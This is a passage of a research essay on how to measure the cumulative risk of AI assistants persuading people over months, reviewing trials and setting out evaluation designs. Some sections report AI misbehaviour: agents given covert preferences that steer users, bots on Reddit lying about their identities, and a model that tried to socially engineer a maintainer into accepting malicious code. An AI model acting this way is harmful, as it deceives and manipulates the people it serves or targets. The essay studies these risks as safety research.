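The result may mean that the covert arguments were much weaker than the open one, or that the policy seldom came up. If influence fades by 60% a month and the covert attempts were spread evenly over the eight weeks, an attempt would have kept about 48% of its effect, on average, by the end. Under these assumptions, the table shows how strong each attempt must have been to produce a total shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

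| Average covert attempts per person in eight weeks | Strength of each, compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about the same |
| 1 | 20% |
| 8 (one a week) | 2.4% |
| 40 (every weekday) | 0.5% |

If only one person in five ever mentioned the policy, the chatbot could have been as persuasive as any tested in the laboratory. The risk would then depend mostly on the attempt rate and be much higher for subjects that people discuss with an assistant all the time, such as what to buy. If the policy came up every week, then covert persuasion barely worked, and more opportunities would add little risk.

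Either way, a year of the same treatment would probably not change the average opinion much. If nothing faded, the effects of six and a half eight-week periods would add up to 0.22 standard deviations, still less than the effect of one open conversation. If influence faded by 60% a month, the total would level off at about 0.04 standard deviations, or a little over 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no question. More people than that may have agreed with the chatbot at some point during the year.

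An average of 0.034 could also hide a small group who were strongly affected. The average would be the same if 2% of users, about 20 people in a group of this size, moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. Those people might be the ones who talked about the policy most often or trusted the chatbot most. Whether the effect is spread out or concentrated may not matter much for a single national policy, because each person has one vote, but it matters a great deal if the chatbot is persuading people to hand over their savings.

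The experiment also covered only one policy, the participants already had a view on it, and the chatbot never changed the subject. An assistant that sends notifications or opens each day with a suggestion could raise a subject without waiting for the user to do so.

### When people ask for help with the decision itself

Covert influence can be strong when the subject is certain to come up. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

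The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The final recommendation was a fifth decision with its own coin flip. The agent's preference made a smaller difference there, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

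Reversing the agent's preference changed the chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. If each of the four decisions independently had a 72% chance of depending on the coin flip that set the agent's preference, more than 99% of the specialists would have made at least one decision that depended on it, within a single session. The decisions were probably not independent, since some people probably deferred on everything and others on very little. Even so, the effect was much larger than the one for the economic policy. The specialists had no earlier position to defend, both options were reasonable, and they had asked for the agent's help. A user who asks an assistant which pension to choose is in a similar position.

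Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that some participants may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. That difference matters little when an act cannot be undone.

Persuasion may also change what people do without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes large experiments that measured both. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. An eight-week trial that measures opinions about a policy therefore can't show how many people an assistant could persuade to sign, donate or buy something over the same period.

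### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A persuader also needs people to keep coming back. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how users' feelings about an AI change when they talk to it every weekday. They took Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and changed its behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal calculations. Adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern produced five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

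In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also chose at random whether each person would discuss personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later for a final survey. Completion rates were high for studies of this length, at 89% in the main trial and 87% in the separate one.

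In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points, because ratings had slowly fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the cold ones, at almost the same rate. A single-session test would therefore have overstated the lasting advantage nearly threefold.

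Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may reflect the coming loss of access more than a steadily deepening bond. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

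Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. In the first week, people who talked about personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who talked about politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information grew from about 4 points to 9. However, personal conversations did not stay more enjoyable, and people found them less and less helpful. Over a month like this, an assistant's influence should weaken if people give way to it because they enjoy its company, but there is some reason to expect it to grow if they give way because they depend on it.

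Nobody in the trial was the target of a hidden campaign. Half of the participants spent a month debating policy with an AI, but the main results concern engagement, attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not opinions on the policies. The trial can therefore show changes in some things that might make people easier to persuade, but it can't be used to estimate the hazard of persuasion.

#### What memory and repetition added

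Memory of earlier conversations made little difference. People noticed it, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had access to their history and 33 when it did not, but it had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. Memory made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, while the warm versions did so by more than 14. Even without memory, warm versions seemed more personalised than cold ones, which may be why memory added so little.

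This is only weak evidence against the idea that a long memory makes an assistant much more influential, because the model used its memory to make conversation and its task did not require it to look for the argument that had nearly worked the week before.

After four weeks of conversations, participants who had used a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings than those who had used a cold one, by about 5 points. In the single-conversation trial, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that the belief requires repeated contact. However, people in the single-conversation trial answered the question a month after their conversation, so the same effect might have appeared at first and then faded. A third group that had one conversation on the last day would help separate the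 effect of repetition from that of recency.

The researchers also recruited separately for the two trials instead of assigning people to them at random, which limits direct comparison. At the end of the four weeks, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in the single-conversation trial, which implies that about 28% did so there.

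#### A minority who want it more and like it less

Participants reacted in different ways that the averages don't show. For 45% of them, both liking for the AI and distress at parting from it increased over the month, and for 18% both declined. Another 14% liked it more without becoming attached. The remaining 23% liked it less but became more distressed at parting, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency.

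Ratings vary from week to week, so some people would fall into each category by chance, and the 23% is not a count of dependent users. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. The figure was one more for every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

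People who had used the relationship-seeking versions for a month were about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. This group matters for cumulative risk mainly because its members may use AI more often than other users and so face more attempts at persuasion. The trial set everyone's use at one conversation per weekday, so it couldn't show whether this group would actually use AI more.

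In another four-week trial, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have sought out the chatbot, or heavy use may have made people lonelier. The trial didn't test persuasion, but it suggests that the number of conversations and the vulnerability of the user are linked. A forecast that multiplies the average number of conversations by the average vulnerability would miss that link.

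### The same debate four weeks running

The *Talk2AI* dataset comes closer to repeated persuasion, because each person discussed the same topic with the same model every week. The topics were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 and Mistral Large.

Each conversation had to last ten turns. The researchers required at least 50 words in a participant's first message and displayed cards that encouraged people to ask for details, give counterarguments or question the assistant's certainty. In hidden instructions, they told the model to point out fallacies in the person's opening arguments and never to let the person change the subject. This made the assistant far more persistent than the one that waited for an economic policy to come up.

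After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how strongly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity. Because each person answered four times, *Talk2AI* can show whether reported opinion change grows or shrinks from week to week, and for which participants.

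Turning those answers into a cumulative risk would be difficult. No comparison group spent the four weeks without an AI, so there is no background rate, and the answers are people's own estimates of how much they changed, not differences between opinions measured at two times. The model was instructed to find fallacies but not to push for a particular conclusion, so it is hard to say what would count as being persuaded. The final sample of 770 was only 29% of those who registered, whereas 89% completed the four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

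The ten-turn minimum also kept annoyed participants from leaving early, and week after week participants had cards with advice on how to resist persuasion. The dataset may therefore be best suited to studying how arguments develop between people who have agreed to continue them.

### A month of help with the news

Even without pushing a particular view, an assistant could make people easier to persuade if they stopped practising their own judgement. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, which followed 67 people for a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. GPT-4o then discussed each item with them for up to nine rounds, using web searches, and argued for what it took to be the correct answer.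 Afterwards, participants judged new items without help.

Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the AI's help. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, and the decline was mostly on the fake items. Rani and colleagues conclude that help from an AI may weaken people's own ability to detect misinformation.

If that is right, the risk of persuasion could rise over months even if the assistant's arguments stay the same. But participants also judged items unaided at the start of each phase, before talking to the AI, and the researchers found no significant change in those judgements over the month. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. People may instead have been tired, or less inclined to think for themselves, straight after a long conversation with an AI that had just supplied the answers, in which case the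 extra vulnerability would be temporary.

The experiment was also small and had no comparison group judging the same news without AI. Each person's unaided score in a phase was based on only four new items. If the items in week 4 were harder, accuracy would have fallen even if no one had lost any skill.

### Why the laboratory effects are hard to find outside

The small effect of covert persuasion is part of a wider puzzle. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money. Anyone who runs a political campaign can use similar models, so the models' influence should be visible by now.

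Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very little evidence of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by AI messages should have favoured the Republicans, who sent most of them. Influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran have been no more successful. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

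These observations are weaker evidence about conversation than the experiments are. AI-generated advertisements are not conversations, and an election result has too many causes to isolate the effect of one. The influence operations that get exposed are also likely to be the clumsier ones. The most relevant figures come from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

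Suppose that such a campaign contacts 100,000 people and about 1,700 reply. If the chatbot changed the minds of 21% of those who replied, as the open conversation did in the trial by Velez and colleagues, it would win over about 360 people, or 0.4% of those contacted. If everyone contacted talked to it, as participants do in an experiment, it would win over 21,000, so a chatbot that is extremely persuasive in an experiment can still be of little use to a campaign.

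Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separated persuasion into two steps, since a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Once they included the cost of reaching people, according to Simon, AI persuasion cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but smaller than one might expect given that AI writes messages for almost nothing.

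Researchers who found strong effects accept much of this. David Rand, who worked on experiments in which chatbots swayed voters before national elections, also says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that it is hard to get people to engage. He still expects chatbots to become an increasingly important part of campaigning.

Tadepalli adds that experiments attract people who are willing to give their attention to a long conversation, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. But recruitment can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the eight-week trial had also volunteered for a study, and one open conversation changed their views a lot while eight weeks of covert argument did not.

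#### Reasons to think experiments understate the risk

Laboratory rules can also make a persuader less effective. Linch (2026) compares two measurements of GPT-4o in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, written for the research organisation Forethought. OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments against those of people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the ratings placed it at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then posted the model's replies on the forum without telling anyone, and it reached about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds.

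The live accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. An ethics committee would normally forbid this, but a malicious operator would have no scruples about it, so Linch considers the live experiment more realistic in that respect. The two percentiles don't measure quite the same thing, since one reflects contractors' ratings and the other the reactions of the people addressed. Unlike most voters, users of that forum have also already offered their attention and asked for counterarguments.

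Linch still gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion. Linch uses the word broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention, which 15-minute conversations hardly test. AI beat canvassers at collecting fractions of a pound, but Linch doubts this is much evidence about larger gifts.

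Some kinds of persuasion would never appear in election results. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions an incident in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt needs the attention of only one person, whose job includes reading what strangers send. The incident doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, and the institute says that examples like this don't establish how effective AI influence is.

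#### An assistant that already has people's attention

The argument about attention applies least well to an assistant that people open every day. Of the 100,000 people in the example, 98,300 never replied to the campaign's chatbot. An assistant that all 100,000 already used would not have to get their attention first. The eight-week trial suggests a different obstacle, which is that people who talk to a chatbot regularly may still not discuss the subject it is meant to persuade them about.

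How often an assistant has a chance to persuade someone depends on the subject. Few people discuss a given economic policy with a chatbot in an ordinary week, but many ask for help with shopping, work or a difficult relationship, and the specialists who worked with a biased coding agent encountered its preferences at every decision. An assistant can also bring up a subject uninvited, at the risk of annoying people or revealing that it is trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues could test the effect of doing so by adding a fourth group, whose chatbot raised the policy itself once a week. The result would show how much of the gap between 1 and 21 percentage points came from waiting for the topic to arise.

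## How to design and report an evaluation that lasts months

A trial in which a chatbot raised an economic policy once a week for eight weeks would measure the effect of only one schedule of attempts. To estimate cumulative risk, an evaluation has to vary the number of attempts, run for most of a year, and record what people do as well as what they think. In *Long-term Measurements*, a review of methods for studying long contact with chatbots, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that controlled trials typically last only weeks. The longest they describe ran for 12 weeks.

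### Choosing what to count

The main result should be how much an assistant's persuasive goal increases the cumulative risk that a person performs one specified act, measured after 30, 90 and 250 conversations. Researchers would estimate this by comparing people whose assistant has the goal with people who use the same assistant without it.

The outcome must be an act that researchers can check. Account records can show whether a participant moved at least £10 of their study earnings from one savings pot to another, but not whether they "trust the assistant's financial advice". Every participant also needs to be able to make the transfer from the first day, for example through a button in the app. If only the persuasive assistant offered the transfer, the background rate would be zero by design, and researchers would attribute every transfer to the assistant's persuasive goal.

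Steps smaller than the main act are worth recording separately. Besides the choices about money, Akbulut and colleagues let participants sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. These steps cost participants no money, so they can't replace the main act as a measure, but over months they may show who is becoming more likely to do it.

At one conversation every weekday, 30 conversations take six weeks, 90 take about four months and 250 take a year. Not everyone will keep to that pace, and a persuasive assistant may change how often people talk to it. Elapsed time also matters. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times, which may be curiosity in one conversation but may point to a serious problem over ten weekly conversations. An evaluation should therefore record dates and report the risk by calendar time as well as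 by number of conversations.

Companies update their models several times a year, so researchers have to choose between freezing one version and accepting the updates. Freezing one version gives a result that is easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the end of the study. If researchers accept the updates, both groups should receive them on the same day.

### Separating the number of attempts from their timing

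If every user faces one attempt a day, the hundredth attempt comes on day 100. A rising hazard could then mean that the earlier attempts had worn people down, or that people trusted the assistant more after three months of ordinary use. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different numbers of attempts, such as 0, 5, 50 or 250 in 250 conversations. By the hundredth conversation, people in the 50-attempt group will have faced about 20 attempts and people in the 250-attempt group 100, although both groups will have used the assistant for the same length of time.

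Software should choose at random which conversations contain an attempt at persuasion. Researchers who test health apps call this micro-randomisation. If the assistant chose, it might try mostly when the user had already shown interest, and its success rate would depend on its timing as well as its arguments. When the timing is random, researchers can compare the same person's behaviour in conversations with and without an attempt.

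One more group would show how much good timing adds. Its assistant would also make 50 attempts, but it would choose when to make them. Any difference from the group with 50 randomly timed attempts would come from timing, because the number of attempts is the same.

The assistant won't always follow its instructions. It may fail to raise the subject, or argue for the act when it wasn't told to. A second model can count the attempts it makes, with people checking a sample. The main comparison should still use the groups as researchers assigned them, because comparing people by the attempts they received would mix up the effect of an attempt with the effect of whatever led the assistant to make it.

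### A model of the hazard

Comparing groups gives the extra risk but doesn't explain it. For that, researchers can model the hazard, h, in each conversation. The usual method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of h divided by 1 − h, because they can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a(t) + b × A + c × N + d × S + u

A is 1 if the conversation contains an attempt and 0 if not. N is the number of earlier attempts, and S describes the person's current state, such as 1 for tired and 0 for rested.

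| Part of the model | What it detects |
|---|---|
| a(t), time | A change in the hazard over the months that doesn't depend on the attempts |
| b, an attempt now | How much an attempt adds to the background rate |
| c, earlier attempts | Wearing down or learning by the assistant if positive, growing resistance if negative |
| d, current state | Moments when people are more likely to give way |
| u, a personal term | Lasting differences between people |

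Suppose a(t) stays at −6.9, b is 2.3, c is 0.01 and d is 0.7. A typical rested person, with u at zero, then has a 0.1% chance of doing the act in a conversation without an attempt and a 1% chance in a conversation with one. After 100 earlier attempts, the 1% chance rises to 2.7%, or to 5.2% if the person is also tired.

Two refinements would help test explanations for a rising hazard. Researchers could split N into attempts made during the last day and all earlier ones. This would separate fatigue from resignation, because a night's sleep should mostly remove fatigue but not resignation. They could also add a term for A multiplied by S, to show whether attempts work better on tired people or whether tired people do the act more often with or without an attempt. They should measure the person's state before each conversation, since an attempt may leave someone tired or upset.

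Because the personal term u varies between people, researchers have to calculate each person's cumulative risk and then average the results. Suppose a typical person has a 1% chance of giving way to each attempt, and u follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. About one person in six then has more than 4.5 times the typical odds, which raises the average chance at the first attempt to 2.6%. After 50 attempts, 46% of the population will have given way. Using the typical person's 1% for everyone would wrongly give 39%, and compounding the average of 2.6% would wrongly give 74%.

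Estimating u is difficult when people can give way only once, and sorting can then make c look negative even if nobody's resistance has grown. It would help to add a second outcome that can occur repeatedly. For example, the assistant could argue every fortnight for one of two equally good podcasts, and the app would record which one the person played. People would stay in the count after giving way, and those who repeatedly gave way would show that they are easy to persuade, at least about podcasts.

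### A precedent with models instead of people

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used the same kind of analysis to study how long language models keep to a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine models questions on 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then challenged the models up to eight times, using tactics that included emotional appeals, rudeness and claims that experts disagreed. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and counted a conversation as censored if it had no wrong answer after eight challenges. The data covered 36,951 turns. Because the challenges were prompts and the targets were models, the results don't show how people behave, but two of them are relevant to the method.

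Abrupt changes from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard, while a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapted. Selection could also produce this pattern, because an answer that survived several abrupt changes was probably secure to begin with. A trial with people would face the same ambiguity, since participants who remain unpersuaded after earlier attempts may have become more resistant or may have been resistant from the start.

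The other result is that a model can be good at picking out who is most at risk and still be badly wrong about the size of the risk, which a cumulative figure depends on. The effect of an abrupt change varied over the conversation, which the Cox model doesn't allow for. The model still ranked conversations by risk about as well as a Weibull model did, with scores of 0.86 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its predicted probabilities had an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.18 for the Weibull model and 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. Researchers should check their predictions against people whose data they did not use to fit the model.

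### People who leave

Suppose 100 people start a trial, 30 finish it, and 3 of those 30 were persuaded. Dividing 3 by 30 gives 10%, which is the correct share for all 100 only if the 70 who left were persuaded at the same rate. The true share could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 70 were persuaded, to 73%, if all of them were.

The gap between these limits always equals the share of people lost, so the best way to narrow it is to lose fewer people. If 90 people had finished and 9 of them had given way, the limits would be 9% and 19%. Tracing people after they leave also helps. If the researchers reached 60 of the 70 who left and learned that 2 of them had given way, the limits would be 5% and 15%.

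Nobody expects all 70 people who left to have given way, and researchers can narrow the range further by stating an assumption about how often they did. If they gave way half as often as those who finished, the true share is 6.5%, and if they gave way twice as often, it is 17%. Statisticians call censoring informative when leaving is related to the risk. With a pushy assistant, the relation could go in either direction, since some users may leave out of irritation, with no intention of giving way, and others out of embarrassment at having already done so.

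Informative censoring also biases the comparison between groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. If irritated users then leave the persuasive assistant but stay with the ordinary one, the groups that finish are no longer alike, and the persuasive assistant will seem more effective than it is.

Restricting the analysis to people who finish also discards information. *Talk2AI* recorded 4,447 complete conversations but kept only 3,080, mainly because many people missed one or more of the four weekly sessions. That suits a dataset meant for comparing weeks, but a hazard model can use the excluded conversations too, since someone who drops out after two sessions still provides data from those two.

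#### Quitting the assistant is a result

Participants who delete the app can sometimes stay in the study. If the act being measured is a transfer between accounts, researchers can keep checking their accounts for the rest of the year and treat quitting as a separate result. Statisticians call quitting a competing event, because someone who has quit can no longer be persuaded in a later conversation.

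Suppose that each month 10% of the remaining users are persuaded and 20% quit. After ten months, 32% of the people who started have been persuaded, which describes the harm when people are free to quit. Treating those who quit as censored gives 65%, the risk for someone who keeps using the assistant for all ten months. That figure is closer to the risk for an employee who has to use the assistant at work. A report should give both figures and label them clearly.

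### How many people it takes

By the rule of three, showing that the cumulative risk is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 people to finish the study with none of them persuaded. If only 29% finish, as in *Talk2AI*, the study would need to recruit about 10,300.

Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem of dropout. About 7,300 of the 10,300 would drop out, and if all of them had given in, the true share would be 71%. Even if 89% finished, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the upper limit would be 11%. A claim that the risk is below 0.1% therefore rests on an assumption about the people who left, unless researchers can observe the act in records that cover nearly everyone.

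A trial that compares two groups needs a different number of people. The table shows how many it needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Background rate and rate with attempts | Finishers in each group | Recruits in total if 89% finish | Recruits in total if 29% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 53,000 | 161,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 5,200 | 16,000 |
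| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 33,000 | 101,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,500 | 4,700 |

Detecting an extra risk of one percentage point takes about six times as many people when the background rate is 10% as when it is 1%. Researchers should therefore choose an act that people seldom do without encouragement. Adding groups that receive different numbers of persuasion attempts increases the number of people needed.

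Such a trial is expensive but feasible. Paying participants £12 an hour for 250 ten-minute conversations would cost £500 per person, or £2.6 million for 5,200 people. Recruiting people who already use an assistant every day and paying them only for surveys would be cheaper. Their use would also be more natural, though harder to control.

The result would apply mainly to people like the participants. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between outcomes in India and those in the United Kingdom and the United States. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy studies, although the model strengthened their existing beliefs less often. A company whose assistant is available worldwide can't assume that results from one country hold in others. People who volunteer for a year of recorded conversations are also unusual, and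 Mitchell and colleagues warn that knowing about the recording may change how participants talk.

### Forecasting past the last conversation

A company may want to estimate the risk over a year from four months of data, or over ten years from one year of data. Suppose 5% of people have been persuaded after 90 conversations. The table uses Weibull hazards to show three ways the cumulative risk could have reached 5%, and how it would grow afterward in each case.

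| Hazard | 30 conversations | 90 | 250 | 2,500 (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (shape 0.5) | 2.9% | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| Constant (shape 1) | 1.7% | 5% | 13% | 76% |
| Rising (shape 1.5) | 1.0% | 5% | 21% | over 99% |

The total after 30 conversations is worth reporting because it helps to choose between the rows. Of 3,000 people, about 87 would have been persuaded by then if the hazard was falling and about 30 if it was rising, a difference too large to be due to chance.

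Even a well-measured shape describes only the months already observed. The assistant may run out of arguments, in which case the total stays near 5%, or an update may make it more persuasive. Researchers should forecast the total under several shapes, including one that levels off, and report which shapes the data so far make unlikely. They could also publish their forecast for conversation 250 when they reach conversation 90. Fader and Hardie tested their model of customer departures in much the same way, by holding back five years of renewal data.

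### Protecting the participants

A persuasion experiment must not harm its participants, even if it succeeds in persuading them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that inducing real harm in a study is indefensible, so they used small stakes and fictitious targets. An internal Google DeepMind board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

Invented targets are harder to use over months, because anyone can look up a charity and find that it doesn't exist. Researchers could instead use real choices between equally good options, such as two similar charities or two savings pots with the same interest rate. But people may be easier to persuade when nothing is at stake, so the result can't be treated as the risk of someone being persuaded to give up their savings. Researchers could measure how quickly the risk falls as the stakes rise by including actions that cost participants increasing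 amounts of money, with a guaranteed refund.

Consent is a more awkward problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which people renew or change their agreement during a study instead of signing one form at the start. But each reminder that the assistant may try to persuade them is also a warning, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, and would make the assistant less persuasive. The reasonable course is to give every group the same reminders and accept that the estimated risk may be too low for users who never receive any.

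#### When to stop

The trial needs rules, fixed in advance, for ending one person's participation or the whole study. Persuasion attempts on a participant should end if that person shows distress or growing dependence on the assistant. An independent board should review the results every month and be able to stop the trial if the extra risk passes an agreed limit. If the board used the ordinary 5% significance test at each of 12 monthly checks, it would get a false alarm in roughly one in five harmless trials, so it needs a stricter threshold for each check.

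An automatic monitor might warn researchers before a participant gives way. Li and colleagues built one for their study of models that estimated the chance of a wrong answer in the next two turns. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alert in 19% of those that did not. But 63% of their test conversations failed, and giving way should be much rarer among people. If 100 of 10,000 participants were going to give way, a monitor with the same accuracy would flag 76 of them and 1,881 others, so about 96% of its alerts would be false. An alert could prompt a kindly check on a participant's welfare, but it would be a poor reason to remove them from the study.

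#### Telling people what happened

Akbulut and colleagues ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood the deception. If a year-long trial left this until the end, someone persuaded in the second month would wait ten months for the explanation. Since the main outcome is the first time a person gives way, researchers could instead explain everything soon afterwards and stop trying to persuade that person. They could not then measure how long the influence lasts when nobody corrects it, but that loss seems acceptable.

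People who leave the study early need an explanation too, so researchers have to collect contact details at the start. Since an explanation may not undo months of influence, researchers should survey participants a month later to check whether any false beliefs remain.

A year of conversations also contains a great deal of private information. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users may disclose far more in free text than they had in mind when they consented. They suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before anyone collects it. Researchers can then estimate group averages without seeing anyone's exact record.

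### Cheaper substitutes

Few organisations will run a trial like this for every model. Gausen lists five ways to evaluate an AI's influence, roughly in order of cost: tests of whether a model refuses to manipulate, automated conversations with simulated users, attacks by expert testers, monitoring of real usage, and randomised trials with people. Gausen calls trials the gold standard because the other methods mostly examine the model, while influence also depends on the user, the context and the length of contact.

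Simulated users cost little and expose no one to harm. A thousand of them can each go through 250 conversations in a few days, so they are useful for estimating how often an assistant tries to persuade someone and for finding conditions that deserve a trial with people. But even the estimated attempt rate may be wrong. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy dialogues, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

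The hazard is even harder to simulate. Mitchell and colleagues report that most simulators cover only a few sessions, drift into unrealistic situations over time, and tend to exaggerate stereotypes when told to play people of a certain background. They also have difficulty keeping a character consistent while letting that character's life change. A simulated user that gives way in conversation 180 may do so only because the language model playing it has stopped following the assigned character. Researchers could test a simulator by having it reproduce a finished trial, such as the eight weeks of covert argument about economic policy, before anyone sees the human results.

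Usage logs come from real people with their own reasons for talking to an assistant, and some cover years. They can show how often an assistant tries to persuade users and how users reply. They seldom show what users later do outside the conversation, such as moving their savings. Using a language model to infer beliefs from what people write is risky, since a user who never mentions an opinion may still hold it. Mitchell and colleagues describe such automatic scores as weak approximations that apply only in particular contexts.

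Logs are also poor evidence of cause. An assistant may recommend an investment mainly to users who ask about investing, and those users would probably have invested more than others without the recommendation. Companies hold most of the logs, and users who donate their chats to researchers may differ from those who don't.

Natural experiments can remove some of the confounding. If a company releases an update to a random tenth of its users, it can compare their later purchases with everyone else's, almost as in a planned trial. Comparing two countries that receive an update a month apart is less reliable, because other events may affect purchases during that month. In either case, an update usually changes many things at once, so a difference in behaviour may have nothing to do with persuasion.

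The methods work best together. Researchers can get the attempt rate from logs, use a trial to measure the hazard of an attempt and how it changes, and use simulations to help choose what to test next. Multiplying an attempt rate from one product by a success rate from another would still produce only a guess.

### What company policies and the law require

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical level for harmful manipulation as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model". The word "interactions" could cover months of contact, but the definition doesn't specify how many conversations or how long a period. An evaluator could therefore claim to measure this ability with one conversation or with 250, and the same model might pass one test and fail the other.

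Google's framework counts the extra harm relative to a world without generative AI. Comparing an assistant that has a persuasive goal with one that doesn't leaves out any influence the ordinary assistant has, so an evaluation for this framework would need a third group with no AI. The framework also has lower, "tracked" levels for harm that is significant without being severe, but only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment. It has no such level for manipulation, although many small losses over a long period might be the more likely kind of harm.

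A year-long trial can't fit between finishing a model and releasing it. Google does its full assessment before a model's first external release, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another. It also uses findings from monitoring after release. A long trial could begin with an earlier model and continue after the new one is out, if someone has decided beforehand which results would lead to new safeguards. The findings could be published regularly in safety reports like Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a section on harmful manipulation, including a part on independent external testing.

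Google doesn't recommend more costly security for such models, arguing that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. If the harm does develop slowly, a short test is especially likely to miss it.

European law focuses mainly on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They describe the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as having a similar focus. According to the Act's preamble, harm from exploiting people's vulnerabilities may accumulate over time, but the preamble sets no period for measuring it.

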